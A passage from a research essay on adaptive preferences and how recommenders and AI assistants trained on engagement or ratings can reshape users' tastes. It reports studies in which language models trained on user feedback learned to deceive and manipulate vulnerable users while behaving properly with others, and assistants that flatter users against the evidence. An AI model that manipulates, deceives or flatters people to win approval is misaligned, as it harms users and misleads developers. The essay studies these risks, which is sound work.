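Someone who accepts a bad situation may not prefer it. The philosopher Serene Khader made this point in a 2011 book, summarised in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). One of her examples is a woman who risks catching HIV because she might lose her income and her physical safety if she refused to have sex with her husband. She has weighed the dangers and chosen what seems the lesser one, but an outsider might think that she doesn't care about her health or can't stand up for herself. Outsiders can also mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for deprivation.

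Khader therefore defines adaptive preferences without requiring them to be irrational or unconscious. On her definition, they are preferences inconsistent with basic flourishing that people form in conditions that don't favour it, and might give up if they examined them and their conditions improved. She wants institutions to work out any remedy with the people concerned. This answers the charge of paternalism well in most cases, though she admits it is harder to apply to people who don't want to flourish even after such discussions.

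*Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (2017) argues that critics of utilitarianism have misunderstood what a preference is. A woman who chooses the best of three bad options has ranked those three, but she may well prefer a fourth that nobody offered her. If so, a utilitarian can say that she is badly off by her own preferences. Similarly, a user who always clicks on football in a feed of football and celebrity gossip hasn't shown that she prefers football to history.

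Writers on disability have more reason than most to distrust the label "adaptive preferences". In a 1999 study by Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger, 54% of people with serious and lasting disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues in *The Minority Body* (2016) that dismissing such answers as adaptive assumes what it is supposed to prove. To treat disabled people's satisfaction as a sign of adaptation, we would already have to know that disability makes life worse, and we learn whether it does partly by asking them. Discounting their answers also gives other people an excuse to decide for them, which has already happened to many of them too often.

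Contentment with a narrow set of options doesn't prove that anything has gone wrong. An old man who watches only snooker may just like it, or he may have adapted sensibly to his failing eyesight.

### When the system does the shaping

Nobody gained from the fox's change of mind, but a company can gain a lot if its users come to like whatever it can supply cheaply and in quantity. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) points out that a system can become very good at satisfying wants it helped create, so people's choices are no longer independent evidence of what is good for them.

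Suppose a viewer enjoys 60% of the videos she sees on each of five topics: chess, cookery, football, gardening and history. At first her feed shows her an equal mix. It then shows her more and more football until she enjoys 90% of the football videos and only 20% of the others, and eventually it shows her only football.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Measured satisfaction | 60% | 90% |
| Satisfaction by her earlier preferences | 60% | 60% |
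| Topics she usually enjoys | 5 | 1 |

The developer sees the user's satisfaction rise by half, from 60% to 90%. By her earlier preferences, the feed is no better than it was, because she would have enjoyed 60% of the football then too. If the developer now tests the old mix again, she enjoys (90 + 4 × 20)/5 = 34% of it. The feed produced the whole gap between 34% and 90% by changing her preferences, but the comparison makes the football feed look like an obvious success.

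These numbers don't show that the feed has harmed her. They could also be true of someone who discovers football at 40, joins a club and makes friends there. Whether the change is harmful seems to depend on how it came about and what she would say about it, and neither appears in the three rows.

Whether a system learns to do this depends partly on the period over which developers train it to maximise satisfaction. Suppose the push takes ten days, during which she enjoys only 50% of what she sees, and after that she enjoys 90%. Over the first ten days the push lowers her satisfaction, since she would have enjoyed 60% of the old mix. Over 30 days, though, she enjoys an average of (10 × 50 + 20 × 90)/30, or about 77%. Training a system to maximise satisfaction over a month would therefore favour changing her tastes, even if nobody at the company had thought of doing so.

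### Estimating the shift before it happens

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, studied the incentive for recommenders to shift users' preferences, at a time when companies were starting to train recommenders for long-term engagement. Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, because more content matches them or because people who hold them click more predictably. A recommender that optimizes engagement over a long enough period can therefore do better by moving users towards those preferences.

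They proposed that developers estimate such shifts before releasing a new recommender:

1. Collect records of what earlier recommenders showed each user and what she picked.
2. Train a model to infer her current preferences from her history, and check whether they predict her next pick.
3. Let the new recommender offer items to the model, which predicts her pick. Add this to her history and repeat.

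The method forecasts what users would come to like. It needs an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, but the model learns from the records how preferences change.

A forecast of how preferences will change doesn't show whether the change is bad. Carroll and colleagues listed a few "safe shifts" that they were willing to trust, rather than defining bad ones. These included no change at all and whatever change would happen if the recommender picked items at random, a rough stand-in for having no recommender. They then checked how much users would have enjoyed the recommended items if their preferences had followed a safe shift. A large gap between this and actual engagement is a warning that the change may be bad.

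They tested the idea on simulated users. The table gives total engagement for three recommenders, judged by the preferences users ended up having at each step and by the two safe alternatives:

| Judged by | Looks one step ahead | Looks far ahead | Looks far ahead, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

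The far-sighted recommender got the most engagement and pushed users' preferences towards a single point. Judged by users' initial preferences, what it gave them had slightly negative value. The penalised version was trained to score well on all three measures, and it kept users' preferences much closer to what they would otherwise have been. The loss in engagement was about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this slight, but few companies would accept it voluntarily.

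Evaluation with the learned model instead of the true preferences rated the unpenalised recommender too highly but still ranked it below the penalised one. This is encouraging because no company can observe true preferences. However, the simulation was designed to reward manipulation, so the results show that long-term training can produce such shifts, not that it usually does.

Another problem with the penalty is that it wouldn't protect our viewer, who used to like all five topics equally. The football feed scores 90 by her current preferences and 60 by each of the safe alternatives, for a total of 210, while the old mix totals 180. Her earlier preferences don't count against the football feed because she didn't dislike football then.

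### What real recommenders have done

The field evidence is mixed, and most of it concerns political opinions or what people consume, so it bears only indirectly on tastes. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, by David Holtz and colleagues (2020), may be the most relevant experiment. Some Spotify users got podcast recommendations based on their own music listening, while others got podcasts popular with people like them. Personalised recommendations increased podcast listening by about 29% and made each person's listening about 12% less diverse. There were also signs of an effect in parts of the app that the experiment hadn't changed, which is roughly what one would expect if people's tastes had changed, though habit could also explain it.

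Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the algorithmic feed became somewhat more conservative on current political issues. People who switched away from it showed no comparable change in the other direction. One likely reason is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they kept seeing in the chronological feed. The algorithm had no significant effect on which party people identified with.

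Other large experiments found little effect on political opinions. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) moved Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election. The users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes didn't measurably change. In four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, Naijia Liu and colleagues (2025) gave some participants deliberately slanted YouTube recommendations, which had limited effects on their opinions.

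The null results are good evidence against the idea that a feed can quickly remake anyone's politics, but weaker evidence that years of use have no effect. Guess and colleagues only tested switching the algorithm off, whereas on X the effect came from switching it on. The YouTube experiments were short. Strong political opinions are probably also harder to change than a mild liking for gardening videos.

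*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites a Facebook experiment on 689,003 people as evidence that platforms already shape users at scale. Facebook altered how many emotional posts people saw, which changed the emotions they expressed in their own posts. But the largest effect was only about 0.02 standard deviations, and a change in the emotions people express isn't a change in their preferences. The paper also cites a trial in which people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 American elections reported greater wellbeing. This is more of a problem for satisfaction metrics, since most of these people had presumably been using Facebook because they wanted to.

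### Whose preferences should count?

Even a perfect forecast of how someone's preferences will change leaves open which of them an AI system should satisfy. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, examined this question formally. Developers usually represent what a person wants by a reward function, which gives a number to each thing the AI might do, and they assume that the function stays the same. In the 2024 model, a person's state of mind, written *θ*, can change, partly because of what the AI does. Each state of mind has its own reward function *R*_θ, and the AI's total score is

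*R*_θ(step 1) + *R*_θ(step 2) + … + *R*_θ(last step)

Somebody has to decide which *θ* to use in each term.

Scoring each moment by the preferences the person has at the time is a natural choice, but it can reward an AI for changing those preferences. Suppose an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he would hate now but love once he believed them. The first one scores −100, each later one scores +100, and leaving him alone scores 0. From the third step onwards, turning him into a conspiracy theorist has the higher total. More generally, Carroll and colleagues prove that if a change of preferences is permanent, and the best long-run average score after it is higher than any available without it, a system that looks far enough ahead will always bring the change about. Our viewer's 90% against 60% fits this pattern.

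Using only the initial state of mind causes different problems. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when training starts, the AI will keep him that way, and will pull him back if he begins to have doubts. This approach can even make a person miserable. Suppose Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI serving his initial preferences would urge him into poetry and keep him there.

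Shortening the horizon doesn't settle the matter. A system that looks only one step ahead has no reason to convert Bob, because it counts the −100 and none of the later gains. But it will happily serve clickbait, because the loss of trust comes later. In all, Carroll and colleagues compared eight choices:

| Which preferences count | Main cost |
|---|---|
| Those she has at each moment | It can pay to make her easier to please. |
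| Those she has at the end | Almost any influence is acceptable if she approves afterwards. |
| Those she had at the start | She may not be able to change her mind, and may end up unhappy. |
| Those she would have had without the AI | The AI can't help her improve on them, and may still influence her badly. |
| Those she has at each moment, provided the AI doesn't affect them | Often the AI can do nothing at all. |
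| Those she has now, looking one step ahead | Clickbait pays, and the AI is less capable. |
| One set that somebody picks as correct | Somebody has to pick it. |
| All of them, each of which must find the AI at least as good as doing nothing | Often only doing nothing qualifies. |

The last rule is their own proposal. It allows influence if every version of the person would accept the results, as might happen with a good maths tutor. In Bob's case it allows no influence, because his current self objects. Carroll and colleagues consider this caution the rule's main weakness, and Kanwal and Tran make the same criticism.

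For our viewer, though, the rule is too permissive. Here, "doing nothing" means showing her the equal mix. By her earlier preferences, the football feed and the mix both score 60%. By her later preferences, football scores 90% and the mix 34%. The football feed is at least as good as the mix by both sets of preferences, so the rule allows it. Yet if someone had asked her at the start whether she wanted to lose interest in chess, cookery, gardening and history, she would very likely have said no.

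The rule misses this because each reward function scores what the AI shows her, not how she changes. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can express preferences about influence only indirectly, and suggest letting people's reward functions score the changes directly. That would be a considerable improvement, and it brings the problem close to Frankfurt's question about which desires a person wants to have.

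### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran put such limits at the centre of their proposal, which they call Constructive Alignment. They argue that AI systems can't avoid influencing what people want, because people partly work out their preferences through what they do and the tools they use. They also think that preferences come in layers, from passing urges through practical goals to a person's identity and values. An AI should therefore try to improve her wellbeing within five limits:

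- It shouldn't set her wants against her deeper commitments.
- She should still endorse what happened when she looks back.
- It shouldn't change her preferences too much or too fast.
- It shouldn't make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- The less sure it is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

The limit on how much preferences change is the one that would help our viewer. She would probably pass the test of looking back, because she would be a football fan by then. To apply the limit, the developer compares her preferences with those she would have had under a baseline, such as the equal mix. Her preference for football moved by 30 points and her preferences for the other four topics by 40 each, for a total of 190. A limit of 50 would stop the feed about a quarter of the way through that change.

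The proposal is still a sketch, with no experiments, and it leaves the size of the limits and the choice of baseline to whoever applies it. The formula meant to control the speed of change instead limits how far a person may be from the baseline at any moment. Treating the baseline as harmless is also a problem, because, as Kanwal and Tran accept, staying close to what would have happened anyway isn't good enough for someone who is addicted or facing discrimination. The village women in Andhra Pradesh changed their minds a great deal in a short time, and a strict limit on influence would have stopped the programme that helped them.

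### Does counting options avoid the problem?

Measuring actual options has an advantage over measuring satisfaction, because a feed scored on the number of topics a viewer could watch can't raise its score by changing her tastes. Berlin gave the same reason for not measuring freedom by a contented slave's desires.

But the score doesn't fall either. Videos on all five topics are still there, she knows about them, and she could find one in a few seconds, so even a count of effective options stays the same. To measure a loss, the developer has to give more weight to topics she might enjoy. That brings back the problem with Arrow's measure, because four of the topics are worth little by her later preferences.

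Nussbaum would use other grounds to decide which options matter, but someone still has to make that decision. Ruan, who also wants to judge systems by what they enable people to do, lists some of the questions to settle first, including which aspects of life count, what to compare the results with, over what period, and who has the right to decide. If the people affected list the options that matter, their adapted preferences may shape the list. Women who didn't think of themselves as malnourished might not have included better food. Khader adds that extra choices don't always help. For example, a woman who starts to earn money may face more violence at home as a result.

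The options target therefore works best for things that nearly everyone has reason to want regardless of what they are used to, such as clean water or a way to leave an abusive marriage. For an AI assistant, a developer might also include accurate information about prices or the ability to move one's data to a competitor. The target works less well where wants are mostly a matter of taste, as with a video feed.

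For those, a modest precaution may be more useful than a complete theory. The developer could reserve a tenth of the feed for the four topics the viewer has lost interest in, and let her reduce that share if she finds it annoying. Her measured satisfaction would fall from 90% to 83% (0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 20%), so a system trained only to raise satisfaction would learn to drop those videos. But she would have regular chances to find out whether she still likes gardening, and the developer would have some evidence about this that didn't come from football videos.

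## What happens when systems are trained on ratings and satisfaction scores

Most developers train their systems to raise satisfaction scores, but a developer who reserves a tenth of the feed for chess and gardening accepts a lower score. Hardly any developers train on felt autonomy, so satisfaction metrics are the closest substitute in common use. A supporter of felt autonomy might hope that people give low scores to systems that push them around.

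### What platforms count and what they ask

Companies can record every user's clicks, likes and watch time at almost no cost, but survey answers are much rarer. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* reports a click-through rate below 2% for questionnaires. Companies therefore use the few answers they get to train a model that predicts how everyone else would have answered.

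The wording of the question matters a lot. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta compared three questions in 18 countries. They tested whether the answers helped predict who would come back the next day, beyond what could already be predicted from people's behaviour.

| Survey question | Correct predictions of next-day return |
|---|---|
| No survey | 78.0% |
| Was the video worth your time? | 78.0% |
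| Does it match your interests? | 78.2% |
| How likely are you to return for more posts like it? | 83.0% |

Knowing whether people thought a video was worth their time didn't improve the prediction. So a company that wants return visits has a reason to train on the last question instead, as Bakhshi and colleagues did. In a 14-day test, visits per user rose by 0.03% and "not interested" reports fell by 2.6%. None of the three questions asks whether the user felt free or what else she could have watched.

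Surveys can still improve a feed. According to Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), when the company's older rules marked a video as matching someone's interests, they were right only 48.3% of the time, compared with 63.2% for a model trained on survey answers. In a test on over 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and engagement rose by 5.2%. The feed also showed more niche videos and fewer generically popular ones. But a company has good reason to release and publicise changes that raise both satisfaction and use, so we are less likely to hear about a change that made people happier but led them to use the app less.

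### The host and the potato chips

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) argues that platforms misjudge what people want when they infer it from their behavior. A party host would make the same mistake if he saw a guest eat nearly a whole bowl of potato chips, concluded that she loves chips and refilled the bowl, when she was hoping someone would take it away.

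In one model, a user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. Each item in a feed has some probability *p* of triggering the impulsive side. If it does, she goes straight to the next item without deciding anything. Otherwise, her reflective side decides whether to stay. The reflective side gets value from only a limited number of items, and it takes the impulsive side into account when deciding whether to open the app at all.

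Suppose she wants ten items on average, and each of those is worth 1.5 to her. Every item, wanted or not, takes time that would be worth 1 to her elsewhere. If nothing hooks her, she watches ten and gains 10 × 0.5 = 5. Otherwise, she watches an average of *p*/(1 − *p*) more items after she has had enough, and loses 1 on each.

| Chance that an item hooks her | Items per visit | Net gain per visit |
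|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 5 |
| 50% | 11 | 4 |
| 80% | 14 | 1 |
| 90% | 19 | −4, so she stops visiting |

A company that tracks only engagement sees steady progress until she deletes the app.

Longer visits can also be a good sign. If the company starts from the 50% row and finds better videos, so that she wants 13 items instead of ten, she watches 14 instead of 11 and her gain rises from 4 to 13 × 0.5 − 1 = 5.5. Making the feed more addictive can also lengthen her visit to 14 items, but it reduces her gain to 1. A company that measures only the length of visits can't distinguish these two changes.

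Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform aims only to make its users happy, so the problem would remain even without advertising. They also assume that the reflective side's preferences are the real ones. This second assumption is close to the third target, a person's own values, and someone who enjoys spending a whole evening watching videos could dispute it.

### What Twitter's ranking picked

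In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested the engagement-based ranking that Twitter used before it became X. In February 2023, they collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 users: the first ten the ranking would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. Users then reported how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see more like it.

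The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the recent ones (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). They left readers feeling somewhat worse about those opponents. Users didn't prefer the political tweets that the ranking had picked. But companies train such rankings to raise engagement, and in the later experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, switching to the algorithmic feed did raise it.

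Milli and colleagues also built a third timeline from the tweets that each user said they valued most. It contained less anger and hostility, but may have contained more political content that the user already agreed with. So ranking by what people say they want could make a feed more pleasant but narrower. This timeline drew on at most 20 or so tweets per session, and nobody used it as their actual feed.

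### Feeds that follow what people say they want

More recent experiments have let people use such systems for days or weeks. Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2025), in *News Customization with AI*, built a news app in which AI rewrote Associated Press articles. Some users had sliders to make articles more positive, more entertaining or simpler, and one group could also choose a version called "Facts Only". People in the control group had no sliders, and each got a single unlabeled version throughout.

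People who could choose "Facts Only" spent 46% of their time in it, and people with sliders hardly ever chose the more negative version. People in the control group who got negative articles read about as much as those who got other versions but were less satisfied, so a company looking only at reading time would have missed the problem. The sliders raised satisfaction, and after Chopra and colleagues stopped paying people to use the app, those with sliders spent as much time on it as those without.

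Every version covered the same news, so the sliders let people narrow the perspective they read but not the range of events. Where political versions were available, Democrats spent 24% of their time in the liberal one and Republicans spent 25% in the conservative one, so both groups spent most of their time in other versions.

Asking people to choose can even widen what they see. In Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman's *Frictions in News Consumption* (2025), a simple prompt on Facebook to choose which news outlets to follow made people's selections less partisan and closer to their stated preferences. A 2026 version of the study, covering five weeks and more than 3,000 American users, describes how passively people had built up their lists before. This is somewhat reassuring about the narrowing in the reconstructed Twitter timeline. People may think about what they ought to read when they choose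 outlets, but mostly notice whether they agree when they rate a tweet.

How a system asks people what they want also affects how much it learns. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), people approved of 56% of the posts in feeds built from an interview about their wishes, compared with 50% in their ordinary feeds. Feeds built from a written form did no better than the ordinary ones. Stated wishes may also be incomplete. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the preferences stated in 698 news readers' profiles with their clicks. For 77% of readers, the stated preferences included the category they clicked most, but they missed much of the variety in what people read. A feed based only on the profile would probably include a reader's main interest but miss some of the others.

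These experiments all followed the user's wishes. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) instead ranked posts by researchers' ideas of what is good for society, such as posts that appeal to both Republicans and Democrats. In a six-month test with 9,386 people, the new rankings slightly reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and rose by 0.32 minutes on X. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and their wellbeing didn't measurably change. A company guided by satisfaction would have rejected these rankings, and a supporter of felt autonomy would need another reason to keep them.

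### Which conversations get a thumbs up

Sharma and colleagues conducted the largest study of this kind on AI assistants. They used AI models to look for the potential for situational disempowerment (false beliefs, or judgements or actions at odds with one's own values) in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025.

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgements or actions was rarer, though above 1 in 10,000. These rates are low, but at the first rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software.

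The assistant rarely invented facts in these conversations. Much more often, it agreed too readily with something the user already believed, and the user then built on its agreement. Most people who got moral verdicts or complete scripts for personal messages had asked for them.

Sharma and colleagues examined how users rated such conversations in a separate sample of over 500,000 interactions with thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

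| What the conversation showed | Share of thumbs up |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs, value judgements or actions | Above average for all three |
| Signs that the user had adopted false beliefs | Above average |
| Signs that the user had made a value judgement that wasn't really hers | Well below average |
| Signs that the user had acted against her own values | Well below average |

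The low ratings in the last two rows partly reflect how the researchers found the cases, so they don't clearly show that people mark an assistant down once it has really harmed their autonomy. The classifier often recognised these cases by expressions of regret. It could pick up someone who sent a scripted message and came back to complain, but it would probably miss someone who sent one and never mentioned it again. False beliefs are more worrying for a satisfaction metric, because most of the people who held them had no complaint.

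The high ratings in the first row undermine the hope that users reliably mark down conversations that put their judgement at risk, but they don't show that people prefer to be disempowered. Each rating covered a whole conversation, so a user might have liked the tenth answer and disliked the fourth. Users saw no alternative answers, and people who bother to rate may differ from those who don't. Some of the approval also has an innocent explanation, since a man who asks for a birthday message to his brother and sends it may have good reason to be grateful.

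### What the preference model rewarded

An assistant usually learns from ratings through a preference model, so Sharma and colleagues tested one directly. They generated 3,600 conversations in which a user might invite a disempowering answer, for example by asking what to do about a partner. They kept the 360 conversations most likely to produce such an answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each. Another model judged which answers were disempowering, and the researchers checked which answers the preference model scored highest.

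Picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger set follows the preference model more closely. Suppose half of the possible answers to a question are disempowering. If the preference model always scored those answers lower, the top answer out of 32 would almost certainly not be disempowering. If its scores were unrelated to disempowerment, the top answer would be disempowering half the time, whether it was picked from two answers or 32.

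Following Anthropic's preference model more closely barely changed the share of disempowering answers, much as if the model gave disempowerment no weight. That is better than the user ratings suggested, perhaps because Anthropic had trained the model to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness. But it also means this preference model wouldn't have corrected an assistant that was already too ready to decide for people.

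The test could overstate or understate the effect. The prompts were artificial and chosen to cause trouble. The judging model was noisy and sometimes gave different verdicts on answers with the same advice because one had added "but you know best". Choosing among 32 answers probably puts less pressure on an assistant than a full training run does.

### Training directly on users' approval

An earlier experiment trained language models directly on simulated users' feedback, without a preference model. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) found that the models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users who responded well to it. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the models learned to recognise and target them while behaving properly with everyone else.

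A system trained on ratings can score higher by manipulating only vulnerable users. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and an honest answer gets a thumbs up from 70% of users in either group. A manipulative answer gets one from 95% of vulnerable users but only 20% of the rest. Manipulating everyone would reduce average approval to 21.5%, while manipulating only the vulnerable users would raise it from 70% to 70.5%. The developer would see a tiny improvement, and someone who checked 50 random conversations would have more than a one-in-three chance of seeing no vulnerable users.

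The users in this experiment were simulated and the models are now old, so it can't show how often real training goes wrong. A milder version of the problem has happened in practice. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days of releasing it because it flattered people too much. The company later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs up and down, which had probably weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

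### How much flattery people like

Researchers call an assistant sycophantic when it flatters people or agrees with them against the evidence. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people discussed personal conflicts with either a sycophantic assistant or a less agreeable one. Those with the sycophantic assistant rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

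More flattery doesn't always earn more approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of one model. One was told to put accuracy first, one had no special instructions, one was told to be mildly sycophantic, and one was told to be strongly sycophantic. In a benchmark, a simulated user repeatedly challenged each version's answers to factual questions. In a separate study, 200 people each discussed topics such as a four-day working week with one of the versions and rated it out of 5.

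| Version | Correct answers after repeated challenges | Ratings by people |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | Lowest for respect and satisfaction |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | Highest average satisfaction (4.41, against 3.76 for accuracy first) |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | No clear difference from no special instructions |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | No clear difference from no special instructions |

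A developer who relied on these ratings would reject the most accurate version and have no reason to prefer the ordinary version to one that gave up nearly every correct answer under pressure. Another 198 people used the four versions to improve their emails, and the final emails were about equally good, so the lower ratings didn't reflect less useful help, at least on an easy task.

Naveed and Fain can't say whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the way the model expressed it. If they mostly disliked the tone, a developer could change it and keep the accuracy. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) gives some support for this hope. People found critical answers the least warm, but they also noticed excessive flattery, which made the AI seem biased and less reliable. They seemed to tolerate more flattery in conflicts about personal relationships.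 Training on ratings may therefore produce an assistant that is somewhat too agreeable but seldom absurdly so, which makes the problem harder for users to notice.

### Later ratings, warnings and separate measures

One remedy is to collect ratings after people know how things turned out. *RLHS* (2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, proposes simulating the consequences of an assistant's advice and showing them to raters before they give feedback. Someone who rates advice immediately is rating her own prediction of how it will work out, and the assistant can make that prediction more favorable with false promises. *RLHS* argues on theoretical grounds that training on hindsight feedback generally produces systems that serve people better.

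This should help with the scripted messages that people regretted. It helps the electricity customer less, because a simulated year of bills won't show her that four other tariffs would have cost less unless someone includes them. People who hold false beliefs may also keep approving. Waiting also gives preferences time to adapt, so the viewer who came to love football through her feed would rate the feed higher after a month than after a day.

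Another idea is to tell people what the system is doing before they rate it. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a sycophantic assistant. Some saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted the assistant slightly less (by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations) and thought it less objective. But they were about as convinced they were in the right, and no more willing to repair the relationship. A banner saying only that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect.

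People rate an assistant a little more sceptically after a general warning, but it still influences them just as much. Specific information, such as "There are seven other tariffs, and four are cheaper", might work better than "this assistant may flatter you" because the customer can act on it. The experiment didn't test disclosures of that kind.

A developer could also leave the ratings as they are and measure options separately. Suppose she writes 500 questions whose full range of answers she knows, such as which tariffs are on sale at a given address. She then records how many of the good answers each version of the assistant mentions or makes easy to find. If version A averages 4.6 in user ratings and reveals two of nine tariffs, while version B averages 4.5 and reveals all nine, she can choose version B despite its slightly lower rating. She should probably use this measure only to choose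 between finished versions, and keep it out of training. An assistant trained to raise it might learn to recite long lists, much as one trained on empowerment can pursue influence that serves nobody's goals.

That would catch the assistant with the secret commission, but not one that confirms a user's belief that her neighbours are spying on her, because she may have as many options as before but misunderstand what they are for. In that case, the developer needs to test whether the assistant sticks to the truth when a user pushes back, because the user's own rating doesn't measure that.
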